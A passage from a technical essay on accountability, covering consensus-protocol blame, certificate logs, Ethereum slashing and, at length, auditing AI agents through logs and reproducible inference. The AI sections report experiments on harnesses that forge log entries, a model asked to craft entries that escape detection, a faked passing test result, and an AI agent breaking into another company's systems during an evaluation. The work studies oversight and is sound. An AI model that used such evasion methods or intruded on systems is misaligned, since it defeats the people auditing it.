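Lewis-Pye and colleagues therefore first discard views that don't fit the pattern. They keep a view only if a majority blamed at least a third of the nodes in it, and if this blamed group overlaps by at least a sixth of all nodes with each of the groups blamed in at least half of the views. Every timely view passes this test, because two groups of 34 drawn from the same 49 faulty nodes have at least 19 in common. Any other view that passes must share at least 17 blamed nodes with a timely one, and those nodes are all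 faulty. Timely views still outnumber the others, so the majority blamed an average of at least 25.5 faulty nodes per remaining view. That is more than half of 49, so at least one faulty node must have been blamed in more than half of the remaining views. No correct node can have been blamed that often, because the majority never blames one in a timely view.

A faulty leader can stall a view alone, so the full method examines groups of views large enough that each group probably includes a correct leader. It can also identify multiple culprits, finding close to 27 if up to 40 of 100 nodes may be faulty and messages are late a third of the time.

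A record of blame is weaker proof than a pair of contradictory votes, which convinces an outsider no matter how the other nodes behave. The record convinces only someone who already accepts that most of the nodes are correct and that the network worked most of the time. If either assumption is wrong, the procedure can blame a correct node.

### When participants come and go

All the overlap arguments so far assume a fixed list of nodes, because nodes can't tell whether 67 votes make a quorum unless they know that there are 100 nodes. Bitcoin and similar systems let participants leave and return whenever they like, and whoever is online extends the ledger, even if that is only ten participants.

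Komatovic, Lewis-Pye and colleagues (2025) note in *From Permissioned to Proof-of-Stake Consensus* that a protocol with even minimal guarantees in this setting can't be accountable, even if every message arrives on time. Suppose 50 participants sign one version of the ledger and 50 others sign a conflicting version. One group must have worked in secret and withheld its messages. But nobody has signed both versions, and each looks just as it would if the other 50 had been offline, so an outsider who arrives later can't tell which group cheated.

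*The Availability-Accountability Dilemma and its Resolution via Accountability Gadgets* (2021), by Neu, Tas and Tse, deals with this conflict by giving users two ledgers. The first keeps growing with whoever is online. At intervals, a fixed list of members uses an accountable voting protocol to choose a checkpoint in it, and the second ledger is everything up to the latest checkpoint. If too few members are online, the checkpoints stop but the first ledger continues. If two checkpoints ever conflict, the votes prove who was responsible. A seller could rely on the first ledger for a coffee but wait for a checkpoint when selling a house.

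### Removing the culprits and starting again

Once correct nodes can prove who caused a conflict, they can expel the culprits and continue without them. *Beyond Optimal Fault-Tolerance* (Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden, 2025) calculates how much protection this adds. Suppose a protocol has 90 nodes and masks faults as long as fewer than 30 (a third) are faulty.

| | Nodes | Faulty, if 49 at the start | Faulty, if 59 at the start |
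|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 90 | 49 | 59 |
| After the first conflict exposes 30 | 60 | 19 | 29 |
| After a second conflict exposes 20 | 40 | – | 9 |

With 49 faulty nodes, the attacker can cause one conflict. Only 19 of the remaining 60 nodes are then faulty, which is less than a third, so a second conflict is impossible. With 59 faulty nodes, the attacker can cause two conflicts but not a third. In general, an attacker with less than five-ninths of the nodes can cause at most one conflict, and one with less than two-thirds can cause at most two. Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden proved that no protocol with the same ordinary guarantees can improve on these limits.

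During recovery, correct nodes may have different proofs and different versions of the ledger, so they need to agree on whom to expel and where to restart. A leader proposes a list of nodes to expel, with proof against each one, and only the nodes that are not on the list may vote on it. The first conflict exposes at least a third of all nodes, so if fewer than two-thirds of the nodes were faulty, most of the voters are correct. Each node also reports the ledger it had when recovery began. The new ledger starts with the longest sequence of transactions that more than half of the voters reported.

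Some transactions may still have to be undone. To limit how many, the protocol assumes that around the time of an attack, every message arrives within a time Δ*, which may be far longer than the usual delay. A node treats a transaction as safe from reversal only if no conflict has appeared for 2Δ*. This is long enough for the transaction to reach every correct node and for news of any conflict to come back. If Δ* is one hour, a seller who waits two hours and sees no conflict before handing over the goods can't lose the payment. Without such a limit on delays, no protocol can guarantee how far back a recovery might go.

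*BlueBottle* (Vander Vos, Sonnino and colleagues, 2025) divides the work between a fast core, which processes transactions, and a larger, slower guard layer, which includes the core nodes, watches for faults and oversees recovery. The core needs 5*t* + 1 nodes to mask *t* faults, so it tolerates fewer faults than PBFT but commits transactions sooner. With 101 core nodes, it masks 20 faults and uses quorums of 81.

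Users can accept a transaction after two message delays, which is safe if no more than 20 of the 101 core nodes are faulty, or wait for a checkpoint, which takes four message delays but gives more protection. Two conflicting checkpoints would each need a quorum of 81 nodes, and any two such quorums share at least 61 members, so checkpoints are safe as long as no more than 60 core nodes sign contradictory statements.

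If the core fails, the guards agree on a list of at least 21 culprits and expel them. Even if 60 core nodes were faulty, at most 39 of the remaining 80 are, so correct nodes are in the majority again. They restart from the latest checkpoint, so users who waited for a checkpoint lose nothing. The guards' agreement requires that fewer than half of all the nodes, weighted by the money each has deposited, are faulty and that messages arrive within a known time.

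Vander Vos and colleagues built and tested the core, which committed transactions 20–25% faster than a comparable protocol with 3*t* + 1 nodes. They gave proofs for the guard layer but no measurements. How the guards handle silent nodes depends heavily on the assumed limit on message delays. If no message from a core node arrives before a timer expires, the guards blame it, and other nodes then have a short grace period to clear it by passing on its missing message. After that, a majority of the guards can have it expelled. A correct node whose messages take longer than the assumed limit could therefore lose its place, and perhaps its deposit, whereas PeerReview would only suspect it until it answered.

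## How has accountability worked in deployed systems?

Two large public systems rely on accountability. Certificate Transparency keeps public logs of the certificates that websites use to prove their identity, so that anyone can look for certificates that should not exist. It depends on people to read the logs and decide what to do about a fault. Ethereum, a blockchain with its own currency, ether (ETH), automatically takes ether from nodes that sign contradictory votes.

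### How the certificate logs work

When a browser connects to a website, the site presents a certificate, a signed statement that a particular public key belongs to a particular name or network address. The signature comes from a certification authority, an organisation that is supposed to check that whoever requests a certificate controls the name in it. Browsers and operating systems each have a list of authorities they trust, called a root store. One careless or compromised authority on that list can put any website at risk. In 2011, as Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) recounts, attackers broke into the Dutch authority DigiNotar and used its keys to issue hundreds of certificates. Certificate Transparency was a response to that attack. It works as follows:

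1. An authority submits each new certificate to several logs run by independent organisations. Each log returns a signed timestamp.
2. The website presents these timestamps with its certificate. Many browsers reject a certificate that lacks timestamps from at least two logs.
3. Programs called monitors search the logs for new certificates and can alert a website's owner to any that contain its name.
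4. If the owner didn't authorise a certificate, it can ask the authority to revoke it. It can also complain to the companies that run the root stores, which can block the certificate or stop trusting the authority.

The logs are append-only. Their entries form a tree of hashes like Crosby and Wallach's, so an operator can't remove or change one unnoticed.

Certificate Transparency monitors have nothing they can replay to detect a wrongly issued certificate, which has a genuine signature and may look like any other. Often only the owner of the domain name knows that nobody requested the certificate. PeerReview assigns witnesses to every node, but Certificate Transparency leaves it to owners to watch for certificates issued for their own names.

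### Twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1

The address 1.1.1.1 belongs to a Cloudflare service that millions of devices use to look up the network addresses of websites. Between February 2024 and August 2025, the Croatian authority Fina issued twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1 without Cloudflare's permission. Anyone who had a matching private key and could intercept the traffic could have impersonated the service to devices that trusted Fina. Microsoft's root store included Fina, but those of Apple, Android, Mozilla and Chrome did not.

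Cloudflare found no evidence that anyone had misused the certificates. Fina said it had entered the wrong addresses while testing its own systems. It also said it had destroyed the private keys, which Cloudflare could not verify.

The first public report appeared on 1 September 2025, more than 18 months after Fina issued the first certificate on 18 February 2024. If Fina logged the certificates as it issued them, the evidence was public for that whole period. An outsider could have noticed the problem, because the certificates also contained domain names that mostly didn't exist, and at least one named a fictional company called "TEST D.D." By the time of the report, Fina had revoked nine of the twelve certificates, some within minutes, but the other three were still valid, and one of those remained valid for 102 days.

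Cloudflare runs both a log and a monitor that alerts its customers to suspicious certificates, but it missed these certificates for three reasons. Its monitor didn't send alerts for certificates issued to IP addresses. Its filters were too weak to handle the large number of certificates Cloudflare legitimately obtains. And it hadn't turned on alerts for all its own domains because they were too noisy. Staff then misjudged two private reports in early September.

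The response was much faster. Cloudflare's team saw a report on a public mailing list at 10:59 on 3 September. Microsoft was blocking the certificates by 21:27 that day, and Fina revoked the last of them the next morning. The logs therefore led directly to a sanction, though a mild one, because Microsoft did not block Fina itself.

Cloudflare called the discovery lucky. Browsers require log timestamps, but most programs that use 1.1.1.1 don't, so the certificates would have worked in those programs even if Fina had never logged them.

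### Withdrawing trust from an authority

Browser makers can also stop trusting an authority altogether, which threatens its certificate business. Chrome and Mozilla stopped trusting Entrust certificates issued after November 2024 because of concerns about the company's compliance with security standards. According to Cloudflare, Entrust then arranged to supply its customers with certificates through another company.

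In a more recent case, a security researcher reported on 17 October 2026 that eight keys belonging to eMudhra, an Indian certificate authority, had been so poorly randomised that anyone could work out the private keys and forge a certificate for any website. Google's *Protecting Chrome and Android Users from Compromised eMudhra Intermediate CA Certificates* (2026) describes how Chrome blocked all eight without users having to update or restart their browsers.

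The following month, the Chrome Root Program's *Upcoming change for eMudhra CA certificates included in the Chrome Root Store* (2026) announced that Chrome would also stop trusting new certificates from eMudhra's remaining root. Google acted because eMudhra had not given convincing answers about how it handled its keys, even though Google had no proof that any other keys were weak. Similarly, PeerReview's nodes avoid a node that leaves a challenge unanswered.

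The logs helped Google limit the harm to innocent websites. Chrome still accepts eMudhra certificates whose earliest log timestamp is no later than 16 November 2026. An authority could backdate its certificates, but it can't forge a timestamp signed by a log someone else runs.

### Which contradictions Ethereum punishes

Ethereum's validators are nodes that deposit ether (their stake) for the right to propose blocks and vote on them. Each validator has its own signing key, and one operator may run thousands of validators. If a validator signs certain kinds of contradictory messages, the network expels it and takes some or all of its stake, which is called slashing.

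A validator's vote endorses a recent block and a link between two checkpoints in the blockchain. The link runs from a source, which validators have already approved, to a later target. According to eth2book's *Slashing*, a chapter of an online guide to Ethereum, validators can lose stake for:

- proposing two different blocks at the same height;
- casting two different votes for the same target, even if they differ only in the recent block they endorse;
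- casting one vote whose link surrounds that of another, such as a link from checkpoint 10 to 15 and another from 11 to 14.

Casting a surrounding vote is like abandoning a lock in older voting protocols. A validator that votes from checkpoint 11 has accepted that checkpoint as approved, so it shouldn't later vote from checkpoint 10. Unlike Tendermint's votes, Ethereum's name their source checkpoint, so the votes alone are enough to prove this offence.

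Any Ethereum node can look for contradictory messages. Proof of a contradiction takes effect once a validator includes it in a block, and that validator gets a small reward. The code could also pay the node that found the contradiction, but it doesn't, because whoever proposes the block could copy the report and claim the payment. eth2book reports that enough volunteers have searched anyway, and in practice only one needs to.

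### Mostly mistakes

By June 2026, Rated's *Slashings*, a public tracker, had recorded 573 slashed validator keys in 151 incidents. The largest incident involved 77 keys. Two companies, Kraken and Bitcoin Suisse, together accounted for 207 of the 573.

Almost all of these slashings appear to have been mistakes. The January 2026 edition of eth2book attributes every known case but one to an operator running the same key on two machines, perhaps to keep the validator online if one failed. Even if both machines follow the protocol correctly, they may receive slightly different messages and sign different votes with the same key. An attempt to mask crashes can therefore look like deliberate equivocation from outside. The exception was a validator that attacked a relay, a service that supplies validators with ready-made blocks.

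The slashings of 10 September 2025 fit this pattern. SSV makes software that lets several operators run a validator together. According to its *Post-Mortem* (2025), at 13:17 its monitoring detected a wave of slashings that eventually reached 39 validators, and within eight minutes its staff had established that they all belonged to one group. They contacted the owner, the company Ankr, which shut down the affected machines at 13:45. Two hours later Ankr confirmed that it had accidentally started a second copy of the validators during maintenance. EthStaker's *Mass Slashing Event 10 Sep 2025* (2025) likewise blamed operator error and ruled out a fault in SSV's or Ethereum's software.

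Another validator had lost stake about an hour and a half earlier. SSV's logs contained only one of the validator's two contradictory votes, so the other must have come from somewhere else. When SSV published its account, it still didn't know where. The signatures in both incidents proved which keys had signed twice, but finding out why required private logs and cooperation from the key holders.

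### The correlation penalty

Ethereum charges a slashed validator a small initial penalty and then a second one that depends on how much other stake the network slashes at around the same time. This correlation penalty is meant to punish isolated mistakes lightly and mass attacks severely. The current rules come from the Pectra upgrade, which went live on 7 May 2025 (Modali and Natale, *Ethereum’s Pectra Upgrade*, 2025).

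The initial penalty is now 1/4,096 of the validator's stake, according to Rated's *Slashing on Ethereum*, or about 0.008 ETH on a stake of 32 ETH. Before Pectra it was 1/32, or 1 ETH. The formula for the correlation penalty, in the specification of Ethereum's *beacon chain*, amounts to

penalty = *B* × min(3*S*/*T*, 1)

where *B* is the validator's stake, *T* is the total active stake, and *S* is all the stake slashed in a period of about 36 days, half before the validator's own slashing and half after. The network charges the penalty at the end of that period.

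Suppose there are one million validators with 32 ETH each:

| Validators slashed in the period | Share of stake | Correlation penalty | Loss per validator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001% | 0.0003% | 0.0001 ETH |
| 40 | 0.004% | 0.012% | 0.004 ETH |
| 10,000 | 1% | 3% | 0.96 ETH |
| 333,334 | One third | 100% | 32 ETH |

The penalty reaches 100% at one third because that share of the stake must vote twice before two conflicting checkpoints can both get a quorum. The previous formula had the same multiplier but rounded down to a whole ether, so validators would have paid nothing extra in the 1% case.

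A slashed validator also pays for 36 days of missed votes, even if it keeps voting. By eth2book's estimate, this costs up to 0.08 ETH when there are 500,000 validators. For an isolated mistake, that is much more than the two slashing penalties combined.

### Does it encourage operators to diversify?

If a bug in a program that validators run causes every copy to sign contradictory votes, the penalty grows with the share of all stake that the program's users hold. If they hold 2%, each loses 6% of their deposit, and if they hold 40%, each loses all of it. An operator therefore has a financial reason to choose a less popular program, or to spread its validators across several programs and locations so they are less likely to fail together.

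Validators run by the same operator tend to fail together. *Supporting decentralized staking through more anti-correlation incentives*, a post on Ethereum's research forum, compared groups of validators run by the same operator with artificial groups that had similar failure rates. Brief lapses in voting coincided 78% more often in the real groups, and longer outages 7% more often. The post proposed making the ordinary penalty for a missed vote depend on how many other validators missed theirs. A later draft Ethereum Improvement Proposal would multiply that penalty by up to 256 when a large share of stake goes offline.

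One participant in the forum discussion objected that honest validators shouldn't have to pay for a correlation they didn't choose. Another replied that they do choose it, because nobody forces them to run the same program as everyone else or to use a popular cloud provider. That is partly right, but an operator can't control what others choose, and the second participant acknowledged that nobody knows exactly how many validators use each program. With the same 32 ETH deposit and the same bug, one honest operator can lose 2 ETH and another the whole deposit, depending on what other operators chose.

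Correlated penalties might also favour the large operators they are meant to restrain. A participant in the discussion pointed out that professionals can afford round-the-clock staff and switch quickly between programs when one has a bug. On the forum of another blockchain, Cosmos, the proposal *Proportional Slashing* drew a similar objection that large operators can buy special hardware that makes double-signing much less likely, while many small ones keep their keys on an ordinary disk.

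Rated's figures are consistent with this concern. Operators with more than 5,000 keys account for 243 of all slashed keys, but only one of those slashings happened in the two years to June 2026. People running validators on their own had 62 slashings in the same period. The correlation penalty can hardly explain the difference, because no incident has involved anywhere near 1% of stake. The claim that the penalty persuades operators to diversify still rests on reasoning about incentives, since no large penalty has yet tested it.

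### Has accountability deterred anyone?

A low number of slashings isn't enough to establish that the penalties deter attacks, because attacks that nobody attempts leave no record. No attacker has tried to double-sign with anything close to a third of Ethereum's stake. This may be because attackers would risk losing all of that stake, because acquiring it would cost too much, or because they have no profitable use for it.

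The Pectra upgrade cut the initial slashing penalty by a factor of 128, which allows a rough test of whether penalties make operators more careful. Rated's figures imply that 50 keys were slashed in the year to June 2025, a period almost entirely before the change, and 92 in the following year. Excluding the 39 slashed because of Ankr's mistake leaves 53 in the second year. Operators seem to have been about as careful as before, but a single year is weak evidence, and slashed operators still lose their place in the network.

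Certificate Transparency did not deter Fina from repeating its mistake. Fina revoked three of the certificates on 6 November 2024, then issued six more for the same address in 2025. Public logs do little to discourage carelessness when nobody reads them. The Entrust and eMudhra cases make the threat of exclusion credible, but they don't show whether other authorities have become more careful as a result.

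Slashing also does not compensate the victims of an attack. *Accountable Liveness* (Lewis-Pye, Roughgarden, et al.) mentions that a system could use confiscated stake to pay for the damage, but Ethereum destroys most of it.

Many harmful acts involve no contradictory signatures. In October 2026 the wallet company MetaMask began withdrawing about 17,000 validators, with 523,000 ETH at stake, after a theft of validator rewards (Harrison, *MetaMask unstakes $1.4B of ETH after validator rewards stolen*, 2026). Stealing rewards isn't a slashable offence, and neither is voting consistently for an invalid block, as most validators did in 2025 on Holesky, an Ethereum test network.

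## Can an AI agent's actions be logged and replayed?

An AI agent is a language model connected to software tools that let it search files, run programs or send messages. The model only produces text, so a program called a harness sends it the task, carries out the tool calls in its output, returns the results, and usually keeps the log. To audit an agent the way PeerReview audits a server, a witness needs a log that the harness can't falsify without being detected, and a way to rerun the model and get the same output. Both are technically possible, but agents rarely have either.

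### A log with only one author

Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, examined sixteen agent frameworks and found that none keeps a record that an outsider can check without trusting the framework. Thirteen keep nothing of the kind. The other three keep a log that only accepts new entries, but the framework itself writes those entries. (A language model read the source code and gave the verdicts. A second model, from another company, agreed on fifteen of them and gave the remaining framework partial credit.)

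A hash chain shows only that nobody changed the log after the harness wrote it, so it doesn't detect false entries that the harness itself writes. The researchers added a hash chain to the log of one harness, aider, and then made aider write false entries as it ran. In 14 runs aider left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it added a sentence that the model never produced. The hash chain verified in all 28 runs.

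Logs can also mislead when nobody is cheating. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, accepts one tool call per turn. If the model sends three at once, SWE-agent rejects the reply and asks for a single call. It logs neither the reply nor the rejection, so the log looks complete even though that exchange is missing.

Dai and colleagues also tested whether a careful reader could spot a false record. They took 115 records of agents working on short programming tasks and made a copy of each with one entry removed, changed or invented. Three language models and a group of human volunteers then read one record at a time and judged whether anyone had altered it.

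| Reader | Altered records flagged | Clean records flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| Humans (majority of three) | 37% | 10% |

Gemini caught the most alterations, but it also flagged two in five clean records. Claude rarely flagged a clean record but missed half of the altered ones. The same models identified what had gone wrong in a run in 74–91% of cases. A reader can therefore convincingly explain a failure from a false record. Stronger models might catch more alterations, but an exchange that is cleanly removed may leave no trace in the record.

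### The other party's copy

The researchers then added a second record, called a ledger. A separate process logged everything that passed between the harness and the model, along with every program the harness started and every file it changed. The harness could not write to this ledger. A short program compared the two records, treating entries found only in the ledger as omissions from the harness's log and entries found only in the log as invented or altered.

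In the strictest test, the researchers fixed all the comparison rules before the runs. The comparison caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 clean records. It also found real gaps in some of the clean records, where SWE-agent itself had dropped tool calls. In an earlier test, the comparison caught 109 of 115 alterations, but it also flagged 37 of 115 clean records until the researchers added more exemptions for text that a harness legitimately writes itself.

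A language model was also given the rules and asked to invent log entries that would escape detection. Of the model's 100 attempts, the original comparison missed the 35 that repeated a genuine sentence from the same record. A revised comparison lets each message in the ledger account for only one log entry, and it caught all 50 attempts in the second round.

PeerReview gets its second record from the other party to each conversation. If the harness and the model's provider were both PeerReview nodes, the harness could not invent a reply without forging the provider's signature, and its own signed acknowledgments would reveal any reply it left out. The ledger makes the same two checks possible. Aider's hash chain failed because it contained only aider's own commitments.

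The ledger is weaker than PeerReview's signatures in that whoever runs it could rewrite it. A copy held by the model's provider would remove this weakness. Dai and colleagues retrieved the provider's stored copies of 708 model calls, and all matched the ledger exactly.

Providers often have such records already. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Ben Chayim et al., 2026) points out that an agent's operator controls the harness and the tools, while the provider logs each model call under a customer's account. Neither record is sufficient alone. When an OpenAI agent broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in 2026, Hugging Face could see the attack but could not tell which company's agent was behind it. OpenAI had separately noticed unusual activity in one of its evaluations. Nobody knew who was responsible until the two investigations connected.

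The provider also can't tell whether a tool result is genuine. In 11 runs, Dai and colleagues had the harness change a failed software test into a passed one before showing it to the model. The false result then appeared in the log, in the record of model traffic and in the provider's copy. Each time, the ledger exposed the change because it separately recorded the test program's exit code, the number that indicates success or failure. An agent's tools therefore need a separate record against which their reported results can be checked.

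### What else an audit needs

A truthful log can still be useless if it leaves out the details that matter. Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, list five conditions that an agent's records must meet. Suppose an agent has emailed confidential data to the wrong person:

| Condition | Question for the auditor | How a log can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | It shows a database query but not what the agent asked for or received |
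| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | It omits an earlier version of the email that a safety check blocked |
| Policy checkability | Did the agent break a rule? | It has no field for human approval, so nobody can tell whether the agent had it |
| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | It shows which agent sent the email but not which agent told it to |
| Evidence integrity | Can the auditor trust the record? | Somebody could have edited it without leaving a trace |

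Checking an agent's actions against explicit rules partly makes up for the lack of a reference implementation. Nobody can write a program that specifies every correct action of a general-purpose agent, but a program can check a rule such as "this tool requires prior approval". Nian and colleagues prove that if a log omits a field that a rule depends on, nobody can determine from the log whether the agent complied, however many other events it contains.

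Keeping such records doesn't have to slow an agent down much. Nian and colleagues cite measurements of Aegis, a program that intercepts each tool call, checks it against a set of rules, and writes a signed, hash-chained record. Across 1,000 calls, Aegis added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, while a model usually takes 1 to 30 seconds to reply.

Nian and colleagues put signed records like these at the top of their scale of evidence integrity. The aider experiment suggests that this scale is incomplete, because it ranks records by how well they resist later changes without considering who wrote them. An operator that holds the signing key can sign false entries as easily as true ones.

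### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires AI systems that it classes as high-risk to record events automatically (Article 12). Companies that provide or use these systems must keep the logs they control for at least six months (Articles 19 and 26). The Act does not require a second, independent record.

The EU has postponed this obligation, although *AUDITA* describes it as already in force. An amending regulation took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley, days before the high-risk rules were due to apply. Garrigues, another law firm, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses in fields such as education and employment, and 2 August 2028 for AI systems built into certain products. The European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, also gives 2028 as the year the Act is expected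 to take full effect.

### Why the same question gets different answers

Even if the log is perfect, a witness still has to be able to replay it. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the serving software normally picks one at random, favouring those with high scores. A witness can repeat the random choice by using the same seed, or the operator can turn the randomness off and always take the highest-scoring token. With either method, the scores themselves can still vary between runs.

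Computers round the result of each addition, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. Yuan, Li and colleagues give an example in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (2025), using BF16, a 16-bit number format common in language models. In BF16, the next number after 1 is 1.0078125. Suppose a computer has to add 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1:

- If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets about 0.0043. This is more than half the gap between 1 and the next number, so the total rounds up to 1.0078125.
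- If it adds 0.0016 to 1 first, the result rounds back down to 1. Adding 0.0027 then also rounds back to 1.

A model performs a huge number of such additions for each token, and their order can depend on how busy the server is. Servers process requests from several users together in a batch, and they use different calculation routines for different batch sizes. An agent's decision can therefore depend on how many other people are using the same server. Thinking Machines Lab, in a post quoted by Willison (2025), identifies this varying load as the main reason nearly all language model services give inconsistent answers.

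A tiny difference can change which token the model picks when two tokens have almost the same score. In one case that Yuan and colleagues recorded, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. On a different hardware set-up, "have" was ahead by 46.65% to 46.64%. Once one word differs, everything after it may differ too. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which 1,000 runs of the same prompt, with randomness turned off, produced 80 different outputs. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports that changing only the server's load changed a model's answers to 33 of 1,319 school maths problems.

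A PeerReview witness would treat any of these differences as proof of a fault, and so would expose honest nodes. The witness can avoid this by treating the model's replies as inputs, like sensor readings. It then feeds the recorded replies to a copy of the harness, which is ordinary software, and checks that the copy makes the same tool calls. This check can expose a faulty harness, but the witness still can't tell whether the replies came from the right model.

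### Making the replay exact

To replay the model itself, a witness needs the prompt, the random seed, the sampling settings and the exact weights, which are the numbers the model learned in training. The model's name isn't enough, because a provider may change the weights behind it at any time. A cryptographic commitment "binds particular weights, not a marketing name" (*Seal, Then Sample*, 2026).

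The server must also add numbers in the same order regardless of load. Thinking Machines Lab wrote routines that do this and got identical outputs in 1,000 runs. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that these routines cut the number of tokens the server could produce per second by about 61.5%, and that the developers of SGLang, a popular serving program, later reduced the loss to about 34%. The slowdown can affect all users of a server. In a test from *LLM-42* (2026), adding one request that needed a reproducible answer to ten ordinary requests forced the whole batch onto the slower routines, and total output fell by 56%.

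The slowdown from deterministic serving has since become much smaller. Xin and colleagues observed that many fast routines already give the same result at any batch size, and that results differ when the server switches between routines. Their system fixes the choice of routine in advance for each type of workload. It took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as ordinary serving, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for the deterministic modes of SGLang and vLLM, another serving program.

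Those deterministic modes don't always work. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) varied the batch size and other conditions that should not affect the output. With one small model, three of the four deterministic set-ups gave identical scores every time. With another, the scores changed in all four set-ups under every kind of variation. Their own serving program, also called Vosti, is slower than ordinary serving, but its results matched in all 5,488 comparisons. They proved mathematically that the results would match, assuming that components such as the compiler work correctly.

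Exact replay also requires the witness to use the same kind of hardware and software as the provider, since another type of processor may add numbers in a different order, which can change the result. *AUDITA* also replays requests one at a time on an otherwise idle server. That may be reasonable after an accident, but it's a lot to ask of a customer who only wants to check a provider occasionally.

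### Checks that tolerate rounding

Karvonen and colleagues use a check that doesn't need identical results. The provider and the verifier agree on a random seed, which determines a number to add to each token's score, and the provider picks the token with the highest total. Later, the verifier runs a trusted copy of the model on the finished text and measures how far each of the provider's tokens scores below the copy's highest-scoring token.

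Suppose the verifier's totals are 12.40 for "approve" and 12.38 for "refuse", and the provider wrote "refuse". Rounding could easily explain a gap of 0.02 but not plausibly a gap of 3, and many smaller gaps in the same text would also be suspicious. In tests, over 98% of tokens matched exactly. Given 300 tokens, the method could almost perfectly distinguish a correctly run model from one whose weights the provider had compressed to four bits each to save money. Verifying a finished text is faster than generating it because the verifier can process it all at once.

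The provider can also supply evidence from inside the model. In *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025), the provider records the 128 largest values in the model's last internal layer once every 32 tokens. The method uses the largest values because rounding affects them least. The provider compresses them into a 258-byte fingerprint, and a verifier recomputes the values and accepts small differences. In the paper's tests, this method detected every change of model, prompt or number format, with no false alarms. But Karvonen and colleagues report that TOPLOC's fixed threshold misses subtler changes, such as compressed weights. They designed a fingerprint that detects four-bit compression from only two tokens.

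A more basic weakness is that fingerprints show only that the model could process the text, not that it generated it. A dishonest provider could write any text, run the correct model over it, and submit fingerprints that would pass. The seed-based check detects this, so an agent's audit needs it whenever there is a dispute over whether the model generated the text.

Most of these methods need the provider's help. *From Models to Services* (2026), a survey of security methods for AI services, found only one that customers could use alone to check which model they were getting. That method compares a sample of the service's answers with answers from a trusted copy of the model. It typically detected about 77% of the changes tested.

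Statistical checks lack PeerReview's guarantee that a correct node can never be exposed as faulty. Karvonen and colleagues set their detectors to wrongly flag 1% of honest batches. When they ran one model correctly but with different serving software, its outputs differed from the reference about as much as when they deliberately compressed some of its working memory, so they left the runs with different software out of their main definition of normal behaviour. A result outside the tolerance is a good reason to investigate a provider, but it isn't proof in PeerReview's sense.

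### A refereed dispute, step by step

A cryptographic proof that the provider ran the model correctly would need no tolerance, but producing one is far too slow for everyday use. Karvonen and colleagues cite an estimate that proving a 2,000-token answer from a medium-sized model would take weeks.

Refereed delegation takes much less computation. The client gives the same job to two or more providers and investigates only if their results differ. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) adapts this method to neural networks. The paper describes it mainly for training, but it also works for running a finished model.

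Suppose a bank gives a loan application to providers A and B, with the same model, prompt and seed. Each returns 1,000 tokens. A's answer recommends the loan and B's advises against it. The bank can't run the model itself, but it can act as referee:

1. **Find the stretch.** Each provider sends a hash of its computation's state after every 50 tokens. The hashes match up to token 350 and differ at token 400.
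2. **Find the token.** Both providers rerun this stretch and send a hash after each token. The hashes match up to token 371 and differ at token 372.
3. **Find the operation.** Computing one token takes a long series of operations, mostly multiplications of large tables of numbers. Each provider sends a hash for every operation, covering its inputs and outputs. The first difference is at operation 1,204.
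4. **Do the sum.** Both providers reveal their records of operation 1,204. They agree on the inputs but not on the output. The bank obtains the inputs, checks them against the agreed hashes, and carries out this one operation. If it were as simple as 2 × 4 + 3 × 5, and A had 23 where B had 25, the bank would know that B was wrong.

If the providers instead disagree about which operation comes next, the bank checks the model's published structure. If they disagree about an input, the bank traces it back to the original weights or to an earlier operation whose result both accepted. Each provider reruns only about 5% of the job, and Arun and colleagues estimate that the referee needs about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model.

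As with PeerReview's witnesses, one honest provider is enough, even if the other nine return the same wrong answer. If all ten return that answer, there is no dispute and the bank accepts it.

The method requires honest providers to get identical results, even on different processors. Arun and colleagues wrote a library that fixes the order of additions, but it supports only a 32-bit number format and models that fit on a single processor. It roughly doubled the time needed to run a model with 8 billion parameters, so a client using two providers would pay for about four times the computation of an ordinary run.

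*TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2025) avoids the need for identical results by allowing each operation a small error. One provider does the work, and anyone who gets a significantly different result can challenge it within a set period. The dispute again narrows to a single operation. If its output is off by more than rounding could cause, the provider loses. This limit has to allow for the worst case, and an attacker could change the final result while staying within it in up to 2.4% of attempts on one model. A committee can therefore apply a tighter limit, based on the errors that real processors make. No attack passed the tighter limit, and running the model took 0.3% longer. But the committee decides by vote, so this final step depends on an honest majority, the assumption that accountability was supposed to avoid.

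### What a successful check proves

A successful replay or refereed dispute shows that a particular model processed a particular input with particular settings. Providers sometimes get this wrong, deliberately or by accident. Karvonen and colleagues mention a bug at Anthropic that went undetected for weeks. It kept the company's servers from choosing the most likely tokens, so some English prompts got replies containing Thai or Chinese characters. A routine comparison with a trusted copy of the model is designed to catch this kind of fault.

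These checks don't show that the answer was right. Qin and colleagues state that a system can meet their definition of determinism and still produce the wrong output. If an agent deletes a customer's files because the model misinterpreted an instruction, an exact replay will repeat the mistake, and comparing the agent with a copy that has the same flaw won't reveal it. The replay still narrows the search for the cause by ruling out that the provider secretly used a cheaper model. With an independent record of the tool calls, an auditor can also rule out that the harness altered the model's reply. The remaining possible sources of the error are the model, its instructions, and the people who chose to rely on it.

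Arun and colleagues recommend using providers that are unlikely to collude or to suffer related faults, such as those caused by sharing a data centre. But refereed delegation requires every provider to run the same model, so any mistake that comes from the weights will appear in all their answers.

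## How well can a fault be traced to one AI agent?

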